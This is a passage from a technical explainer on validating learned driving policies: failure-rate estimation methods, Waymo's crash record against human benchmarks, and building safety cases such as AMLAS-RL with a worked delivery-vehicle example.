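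The paper also proves a lower limit on how well the policy will do in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the return against the adversary, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a state, and $D$ measures how far the adversary's behaviour departs from the ordinary traffic model. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is about $140\,V_{\max}$. Even if $D$ is only 0.01, the formula subtracts $14\,V_{\max}$, so the limit excludes almost nothing. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is least likely to hold for the strangest events.

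Testing against a new adversary is still limited, because all these adversaries mainly change another vehicle's path. World Engine's results suggest that practice may help less with other road users. It reduced collisions much more in cut-ins than with pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour its traffic model reproduces less well. A stronger test would leave an entire kind of event out of training. For example, developers could remove every scene in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a vehicle, train the policy on cut-ins and other dangers, and measure how fast it passes the parked van.

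## Estimating how often a trained policy fails

A test built around one danger, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, can show that a policy fails in that situation, but not how often it will fail on the road, because that also depends on how often pedestrians step out. An adversary may cause 100 collisions in an afternoon of testing, but every one of them might require traffic conditions that a car meets once in a billion miles.

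Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguish estimating the probability of failure from proving that failures are impossible and from searching for any failure at all. In city traffic, they argue, it is trivial to show that a car can fail, so the frequency is more informative. They write it as

$$p=P_0\big(f(X)\le c\big)$$

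Here $X$ is a scene drawn from $P_0$, the distribution of ordinary traffic scenes. The function $f$ measures how safely the policy handled the scene, for example by the smallest gap it left to a pedestrian, and a value of $c$ or less counts as a failure.

### What a clean record proves

The most direct estimate comes from driving. Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

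$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If this probability is below 5 per cent for some value of $p$, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than that. Setting $e^{-pn}=0.05$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In recent years, US roads have had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the fleet would need about 395 million miles.

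Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, popularized this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Today's fleets are much larger. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. At that pace, the fleet covers RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. But driving that distance without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than average. Measuring its fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion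 miles at the fatality rate RAND used.

Less severe crashes are more common, so estimating their rate takes far fewer miles. The first three human rates below come from Waymo's benchmark for the areas where it operates. The last comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
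|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |

These rates count vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo points out that US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would therefore make the fleet appear about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

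Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 6 fatal involvements per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 2.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over the same distance about a third of the time.

The rule also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, so strictly, a developer who retrains the policy after 100 million miles has to start counting again.

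### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Because of the curse of rarity, ordinary simulation needs about as many trials as ordinary driving. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing dangerous events more often than they occur and then reweighting them, as developers can also do in training. If the real probability of a scene is $p(x)$ and the tester draws it with probability $q(x)$, its weight is

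$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the hidden crossing once in a million passes, and the tester raises this to 1 per cent. Each such pass then has a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-2}=0.0001$. In 10,000 simulated passes, a pedestrian steps out about 100 times. If the policy hits 20 of them, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{20\times0.0001}{10{,}000}=2\times10^{-7}$$

or one crash in 5 million passes. Without the weights, the tester would report one in 500. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million passes to produce 20 crashes, so importance sampling has reduced the work 10,000-fold. The statistical error is about 22 per cent in both cases, because it depends mainly on the number of crashes.

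The estimate is correct on average because the weight cancels the change in probability:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[x\text{ is a failure}]=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x\text{ is a failure}]$$

This holds only if the tester can draw every failure that could happen in real driving. Even then, an estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the policy also crashes once in a million passes when nobody steps out, perhaps because it swerves at a shadow. The tester has not made this event more common, so 99 tests out of 100 do not include it, and their estimates will usually be near $2\times10^{-7}$, a sixth of the true rate. In the remaining test, the swerve has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to one crash in 10,000 passes.

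Long rollouts cause another difficulty, because the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of all its steps. If the tester makes another driver's action 10 per cent more likely at each of the 200 steps in twenty seconds of driving, the rollout's weight is about 5 in a billion. A few rollouts with much larger weights can then dominate the average.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to test the car, while keeping the car's own policy fixed.

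In most moments of a simulation, the other vehicles follow a traffic model based on recorded driving, and the rollout's weight does not change. In a critical moment, when another vehicle's manoeuvre could cause a crash, the testing agent chooses how much to raise the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose the model gives a cut-in a probability of 0.001 and the agent raises it to 0.1. The rollout's weight is then multiplied by 0.01 if the other car cuts in and by 1.11 if it does not. If a rollout has six critical moments, its weight is a product of six ratios instead of 200.

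The agent has to learn which moments to change and by how much. Most moments don't help it learn this, so the training program deletes the uncritical states and joins the critical ones. DBusiness' *U-M Taps AI to Make Autonomous Vehicle Testing 99% More Efficient* describes the result as data that leaves out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as a driver running a red light. The outcome of a rollout then directly affects a handful of decisions instead of passing through hundreds of uneventful steps.

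Deleting states does not bias the estimate, because it affects only how the testing agent learns. The test still simulates every step, and the weights correct for every probability the agent has changed. If the agent is poorly trained, the test needs more simulations, but the estimate is still right on average, provided the agent never rules out a manoeuvre that could cause a crash.

Feng and colleagues report that the method cut the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 compared with ordinary sampling. A test that would take 100 million miles would then take between 1,000 and 100,000 miles. They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on physical highway and urban tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, bases its simulations on data from instrumented intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

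The speed-up applies to failures that begin with another road user's dangerous manoeuvre. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also fail without another vehicle doing anything unusual, as the Tartu policy did when it drove round a stop line through the oncoming lane. The test would still count a crash that began this way, but it would find such crashes hardly any faster than ordinary simulation does.

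### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Neural bridge sampling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, moves from ordinary scenes to failures through a series of intermediate distributions. Each stage favours dangerous scenes more strongly than the one before. The density at stage $k$ is, up to a constant,

$$\rho_k(x)=\rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k\max(0,\,f(x)-c)}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the density of ordinary traffic and $\beta_k$ grows from stage to stage. Let $f$ be the smallest gap to a pedestrian in metres, with a gap of zero counting as a failure. A collision keeps its full density at every stage. A scene with a gap of 2 metres keeps 14 per cent of its density when $\beta_k=1$ and less than 0.005 per cent when $\beta_k=5$.

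At each stage, the program copies the more dangerous scenes and discards many of the safer ones. It then uses the gradient of $f$ to adjust the copies in ways that reduce the gap, for example by letting the pedestrian start slightly earlier. The search also takes into account how likely each scene is in ordinary traffic, which keeps the scenes from drifting towards traffic that almost never occurs.

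The program estimates the fraction of total density that remains from each stage to the next, and the failure probability is essentially the product of these fractions. Six fractions of a tenth multiply to one in a million, and each tenth is much easier to measure than a one-in-a-million probability is directly. A neural network also transforms the scenes so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes each estimate more accurate.

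For large samples and a thorough search at each stage, Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is on average at most

$$\frac{2KD}{N}$$

where $K$ is the number of stages, $N$ is the number of scenes at each stage, and $D$ is at least 1 and grows as neighbouring stages overlap less. With six stages, 1,000 scenes and $D=2$, the typical error is at most about 15 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need some 42 million runs to match this for a one-in-a-million failure. The staged method needs several simulations to adjust each scene, but the total is still far smaller.

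The method requires the gradient of $f$, which measures how a small change in the scene would affect safety. Some simulators can compute this gradient. Otherwise, developers have to approximate it with a second model.

### Finding the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that makes a policy fail. The learning agent controls disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor errors, and earns more reward for coming close to a failure and for using probable disturbances.

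Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if its errors in locating the pedestrian add up to 2 metres. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. One error of 2 metres followed by four accurate readings would cause the crash, and so would five errors of 40 centimetres. The five small errors are about 600 times as likely, so the search should rank them higher, which gives developers a more realistic failure to investigate.

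Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, applied this approach to situations such as pedestrian crossings and motorway merges. Their search doesn't need access to the driving policy's internals, but it needs the probabilities of the disturbances. Many simulators don't provide these, so they learned them from repeated runs. They also recorded the closing speed at impact to rank the failures by severity.

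The most likely sequence can belong to a relatively rare kind of failure. Suppose one failure can happen in exactly one way, with a probability of one in a million. Another can happen in 100,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, for a total of one in 10,000. The search would select the single sequence, although the other failure is 100 times as likely. The share of searches that end in a crash also doesn't measure how often the policy crashes in normal driving, because the agent chooses disturbances to cause crashes.

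*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) ranks simulated scenes by a weighted sum of measures such as time to collision and distance to other vehicles. The ranking helps developers choose what to test next, but it doesn't account for how often each scene occurs, so an almost impossible scene can rank above one that cars encounter every day.

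### What the traffic model has to get right

Every simulated crash rate depends on a model of how often events occur and how people behave. The estimate of one crash in 5 million passes assumed that pedestrians step out once in a million passes. If they step out once in 100,000, the policy crashes ten times as often as estimated. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

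Developers can correct this error without new simulations by changing the weight from 0.0001 to 0.001. They can also repeat the calculation for a range of frequencies to see how much the result depends on the assumed frequency. But reweighting can't correct for behaviour that the model never produces. If simulated pedestrians always stop when a car approaches and some real ones keep running, the recorded runs won't include the crashes that result.

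Road data can supply some of the information the model lacks. Pedestrians step out far more often than cars hit them, so developers can measure how often this happens directly from fleet data and use simulation only to estimate how many of those cases end in a crash. If a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 passes, 10 million passes would yield about 100 cases and an error of roughly 10 per cent in the measured rate. Developers can also compare simulated and real rates of hard braking, but agreement on braking is weaker evidence about crashes because a model with survivorship bias could reproduce the braking and still miss the collisions.

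Sinha and colleagues assume that the traffic distribution is known, so every failure lies within the modelled domain by definition. They suggest two ways to reduce dependence on this assumption. Developers can calculate the highest failure probability over a set of slightly altered traffic models and equip the deployed car to detect situations unlike those in the model.

### Checking coverage

Developers can test a policy on a list of situations instead of sampling traffic. They start from the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. They divide this domain into categories, and *coverage* is the share of those categories that the tests include.

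The number of combinations grows quickly, as it does for the cells of Mirzarazi's Exploration Metric. Five road types, four kinds of weather, three lighting conditions, six kinds of road user and eight manoeuvres give 2,880. Each combination contains many variations. Liu describes how a cut-in alone can differ in its gaps, relative speed and timing.

Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. In this example, that could take as few as 48 tests, because the two longest lists have eight and six entries. These tests would include rain with darkness and darkness with a cyclist, but might never combine all three.

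A coverage figure also counts every category equally unless developers weight it. Tests that include 99 per cent of the 2,880 combinations leave out about 29. If the omitted combinations include heavy evening traffic, they could account for a tenth of all driving.

Coverage measures only the scenarios on the list. If the list has an entry for "pedestrian crossing" but none for a pavement hidden by a parked van, testing can reach 100 per cent coverage without ever including such a van. The policy may have learned not to slow down in that situation, and the coverage figure would not show this.

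Developers can estimate how often a difficult encounter will be of a type nobody has recorded. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing does this using the number of types observed exactly once. If 50 of 10,000 recorded difficult encounters are the only examples of their type, about 0.5 per cent of future ones will belong to unrecorded types. The estimate depends on how finely developers divide the encounters into types, and it holds only while the cars drive in the same conditions. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

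### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless miles through June 2026 were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
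|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The human rates come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects the injury-crash rate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it assumes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference.

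The figures for serious crashes imply about three, where the benchmark predicts 58. A count this small leaves the underlying average uncertain, but the upper limit of its 95 per cent interval is 8.8 crashes over this distance, which is still 85 per cent below the benchmark. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169, and these made up about half of all its injury crashes.

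Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They read the reports of 977 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. For Waymo's driverless cars, they counted 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show a difference. The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures, but its agreement with Waymo's analysis is good evidence that the reduction does not come from one method of counting.

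#### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of the reduction still depends on the baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the areas where it drives, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people often don't report to the police.

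Critics also object to using the average driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe.

Waymo replies that the comparison measures its cars' effect on current traffic, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The study addresses the objection that the benchmark includes old cars, but not the objection that it includes impaired drivers.

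Another objection is that no average crash rate is enough on its own. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that a car must also avoid reckless driving, even if it is good or lucky enough to avoid most crashes. Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, but most people would not accept it from a human driver.

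#### Too few miles for deaths

Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transportation authority that proving autonomous vehicles save lives would take more than 100 million miles. Companies were then citing 5 million. Waymo has since passed 100 million miles, but whether its vehicles save lives is still an open question. *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast episode, puts Waymo's data about a billion miles short.

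At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times in 271 million miles. A fleet with zero or one involvement would have a statistically significant reduction, but a fleet with two would not quite, so one or two crashes could change the result. Over a billion miles, human drivers would be involved about 22 times, and a fleet with half that rate would usually show a clear difference.

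Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not list them separately. Instead, it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo Driver avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the Waymo Driver would prevent many deaths caused by human mistakes. The simulation can't show how many new kinds of fatal crash a driverless car might cause, because every crash in it began with human drivers.

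#### Changing software

Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software, so years of earlier miles can hide a new version that drives worse. The reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent in an earlier Waymo update, 94 per cent in the data through March 2026 and 95 per cent through June. These figures share much of their data, so they would change slowly even if the latest version were much worse.

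Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the record by version would leave too little data for each. At the current rate, the fleet would have about 0.6 serious crashes a quarter. A version with twice that rate would still have none in about a third of quarters. A doubling would be obvious sooner in more common outcomes such as injury crashes, which would rise from about 34 a quarter to 68. Developers who retrain a policy should therefore track minor crashes by version, although this could miss a change that affects only severe crashes.

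#### Empty cars and crashes nearby

Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was in the car. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries but probably not most of it.

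Critics also argue that a robotaxi can shift risk to others by stopping unexpectedly. Waymo replies that its data include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. However, its comparison leaves out crashes without contact with the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers also omit them. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not appear in Waymo's rate.

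Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the crash record reflects that help as well as the onboard validation layer.

#### New cities and other companies

A good record in one city is limited evidence about the next. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100 per cent reduction from the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the benchmark. Waymo also reports none in Los Angeles, where 67 million miles give an upper bound of 0.04, far below the benchmark of 0.15 for that city.

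The five areas also share conditions that are not found everywhere. None has much snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo argues that its good results confirm its process for approving new software and cities. The results are reasonable evidence that the process works for similar cities, but Waymo has never used it to assess driving on packed snow, so they don't show whether it works for those conditions.

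David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and says that, even if true, they don't apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could not compare the other companies' crash rates with those of human drivers, because only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate them.

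## Building a safety case for a learned driving policy

Waymo's crash record covers software that has already driven millions of miles, but a developer must decide whether a newly trained policy is safe enough to drive before it has such a record. In nuclear power, aerospace and transport, developers support such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions a safety case for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

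### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe", into narrower claims that evidence can support. For the hidden crossing, a narrow claim might be that the car hits a pedestrian at most once in 10 million passes. Fleet data might show that someone steps out at most once in 100,000 passes, and simulations might show that the car then hits the person at most once in 100 times. The argument connects this evidence to the claim:

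$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The context defines where the claim applies, for example on 50 km/h streets in daylight. If the operator adds night-time driving near bars, where people might step out ten times as often, the same evidence supports only a limit of one crash in a million passes. The argument also relies on assumptions, for example that the simulated car brakes like the real one. Writing them down lets a reviewer challenge them.

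Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, context in rounded rectangles and evidence in circles. A diamond marks a claim that still lacks support.

### From datasets to plans

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. The method focuses on supervised learning from a fixed collection of examples. It requires three datasets, one each for training, testing and verification. Developers must not know what the verification data contain, because they could otherwise train the model to handle those examples without fixing the wider weakness they reveal.

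Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset for a reviewer to inspect before training, because the policy's actions determine which situations it meets. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) therefore adapted the AMLAS method into AMLAS-RL, which replaces the datasets with three plans. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how runs begin and end, and what the team records. The internal test plan describes how developers will evaluate their own policy. An independent team writes the verification plan to find situations in which the policy fails, and the developers have no access to it during development.

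| Stage | What the team produces | What changes for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements precise enough for engineers to implement | They describe sequences of behaviour, so they overlap with the requirements for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, with a justification | Three plans replace the three datasets |
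| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log must include the reward and any separate cost function |
| 5. Verification | Results from the independent team | The team follows the verification plan and looks for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log must record sequences of states |

Each stage also produces its own part of the safety argument. If a policy fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage and may change the training plan or even the requirement.

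The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to simulated experience. Simulated sensor readings should match those of the deployed vehicle (relevance), and the simulator should reproduce real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The training plan should encourage exploration and return the agent to earlier states where appropriate (balance).

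The team writes the training plan in stage 3 but doesn't design the reward until stage 4, even though the reward influences which states the agent visits. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it for future work. Until someone resolves it, a developer can follow an approved training plan and still produce a policy trained on a very narrow range of states.

### A delivery vehicle as a worked example

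Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It has to deliver goods without hitting an obstacle and should spend as little time as possible in eight zones where a hazard such as radiation might damage the goods. The positions of all objects are random. The policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

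An analysis of the hazards leads to three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

These limits would be far too loose for a car in traffic, but they make the example easy to check. The policy has full control of the vehicle, so the team uses the same requirements for the policy in stage 2. The engineers also learn that the last two may conflict with reaching the destination quickly.

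The training plan starts with 500 runs of up to 500 steps each. This is twice as long as the energy would last, which gives the agent more time to explore. The team trains the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that uses a critic. If $D_t$ is the distance to the destination at step $t$, the intended reward is

$$R_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)-\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the vehicle hits the obstacle}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it is in an unsafe zone}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

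where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The developers run 1,000 internal tests and pass the policy to the verification team. That team runs 500 general trials with random positions and 250 targeted trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 further runs to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour for a *model checker*, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome.

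| Result | Internal tests | General trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3. The random trials would not have revealed the problem, which supports their case for targeted tests.

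#### How much the trials establish

The general trials do not establish the required 60 per cent. With an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.608\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.608\times0.392}{500}}$$

or 56.5 to 65.1 per cent. The true rate could therefore be below the requirement. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8 per cent, the team would need about 14,000 trials to bring the lower end of the interval up to 60. Alternatively, a better policy could pass with 322 successes in 500 trials instead of 304.

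The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain. The interval for 57.6 per cent in 250 trials runs from 51.5 to 63.7 per cent, so chance could explain the lower success rate. The evidence for meeting the collision requirement is stronger in the general trials, where the upper end of the interval is 7.4 per cent, below the limit of 10. Near the obstacle, the upper end is about 11 per cent, so those trials do not establish that the policy meets the limit there.

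Average time in unsafe zones cannot show whether the policy meets the 20-step requirement. If nine missions in ten spent 10 steps in the zones and the tenth spent 65, the average would be 15.5, but a tenth of the missions would exceed the limit. The team should count the missions that exceed 20 steps. It also needs to decide what share of violations it will accept, because no number of trials can prove that a random process never exceeds a limit. If the requirement allowed violations in 1 per cent of missions, 300 missions without one would be enough by the rule of three.

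The near-obstacle average of 23.48 shows that some missions broke the 20-step limit, possibly because the vehicle enters unsafe zones to get around the obstacle. The reward penalizes a collision as much as 100 steps in a zone, and it penalizes the twenty-first step no more than the first, so the agent has no particular incentive to stay below 20 steps.

#### What the reward leaves out

The distance part of the reward adds up to a simple total. Each step's starting distance cancels the previous step's final distance:

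$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta(D_{t-1}-D_t)=\beta(D_0-D_T)$$

Apart from discounting, the vehicle therefore receives the same reward for arriving after 90 steps as after 240. It also receives the same reward for arriving after its energy has run out, which can happen in training because runs last up to 500 steps. The policy's inputs do not include the vehicle's remaining energy.

In the internal tests, successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps on average. But about a third of all missions neither reached the destination nor hit the obstacle, which means they ran out of energy after 250 steps. Most of the vehicles in these missions were probably stuck or circling rather than slightly too slow. The developers could check this in recordings of the missions and then decide whether to change the reward or the training situations.

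The paper's formulas also contain errors. The reward subtracts penalties that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 points. The conditions for the model checker swap two labels, so as written they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions and reach its destination in at most 10 per cent. The results suggest that these mistakes are in the text and not in the program. The internal collision rate of 7.56 per cent is also inconsistent, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials. In a real safety case, a reviewer would need to compare the documents with the code and the raw results, because a sign error in the code could train the policy to crash.

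### What mathematical proof can add

The model checker's figure of 60.4 per cent comes from the same policy and simulator as the test results, so it does not independently support them. The calculation is exact only for the simplified model, whose probabilities are estimates. The model also leaves out the distance to the destination and the direction of travel, so it can treat a vehicle about to arrive the same as one on the far side of the map.

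Other methods analyse the policy's network directly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the most mature type, which examines one decision at a time. Engineers define a set $X$ of observations and a set $Y$ of unsafe actions, and a verification program determines whether the policy $f$ ever chooses an unsafe action for any of those observations:

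$$\exists\,x\in X:\ f(x)\in Y\ ?$$

At the hidden crossing, $X$ might contain every observation with a parked van 20 to 30 metres ahead and a speed between 45 and 50 km/h, allowing for half a metre of sensor error. $Y$ might contain every output that speeds the car up. If the program proves that no observation in $X$ leads to an output in $Y$, the result covers all of $X$, which no finite number of tests could do. But the policy could still hold its speed past the van, because $Y$ doesn't include holding speed.

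Even a proof that the policy brakes at each such moment would not show that the car slows down enough, because that depends on a sequence of decisions and on what other road users do. Verifying a sequence requires a model of those road users, and the computation grows rapidly with the number of steps. Marzari and colleagues list rare events, uncertain environments and Transformers among the unsolved problems. One of the Tartu policies uses a Transformer architecture.

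A newer approach maps the whole region of observations in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Developers could use the map to decide where the policy needs more training. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods covered about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds or less. Driving networks that work from camera images are far larger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that public evidence for such systems still consists mainly of benchmark results. For now, proofs are more practical for small parts of a driving system, such as a simple safety check, than for the whole policy.

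### Other safety cases for learning systems

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives the most general argument, for a system that keeps learning while it operates. To be acceptably safe, the system must be safe in its current configuration and stay safe as learning changes its behaviour. If it can't, it must be able to move safely into a fail-safe state. The move itself can be dangerous, so in the paper's example a car keeps control until its speed is low enough for a human driver to take over.

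Bragg and Habli also warn that restricting what an agent may learn can prevent it from discovering the safest action, as a shield can when it blocks every narrow gap. They suggest letting the agent make mistakes in simulation, but recognise that the simulator may differ from the real world. Their paper provides the structure of the argument but not the evidence.

Sivakumar, at York University in Toronto, built a more concrete safety case for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car. Other researchers had already trained its policy to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights, with up to three other cars present. Sivakumar therefore used only the AMLAS stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment, and left out the stages for data, training and verification. This shows that a team can write a safety case for an existing system, but it was in the omitted stages that a team would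 examine what the policy had tried and where it failed.

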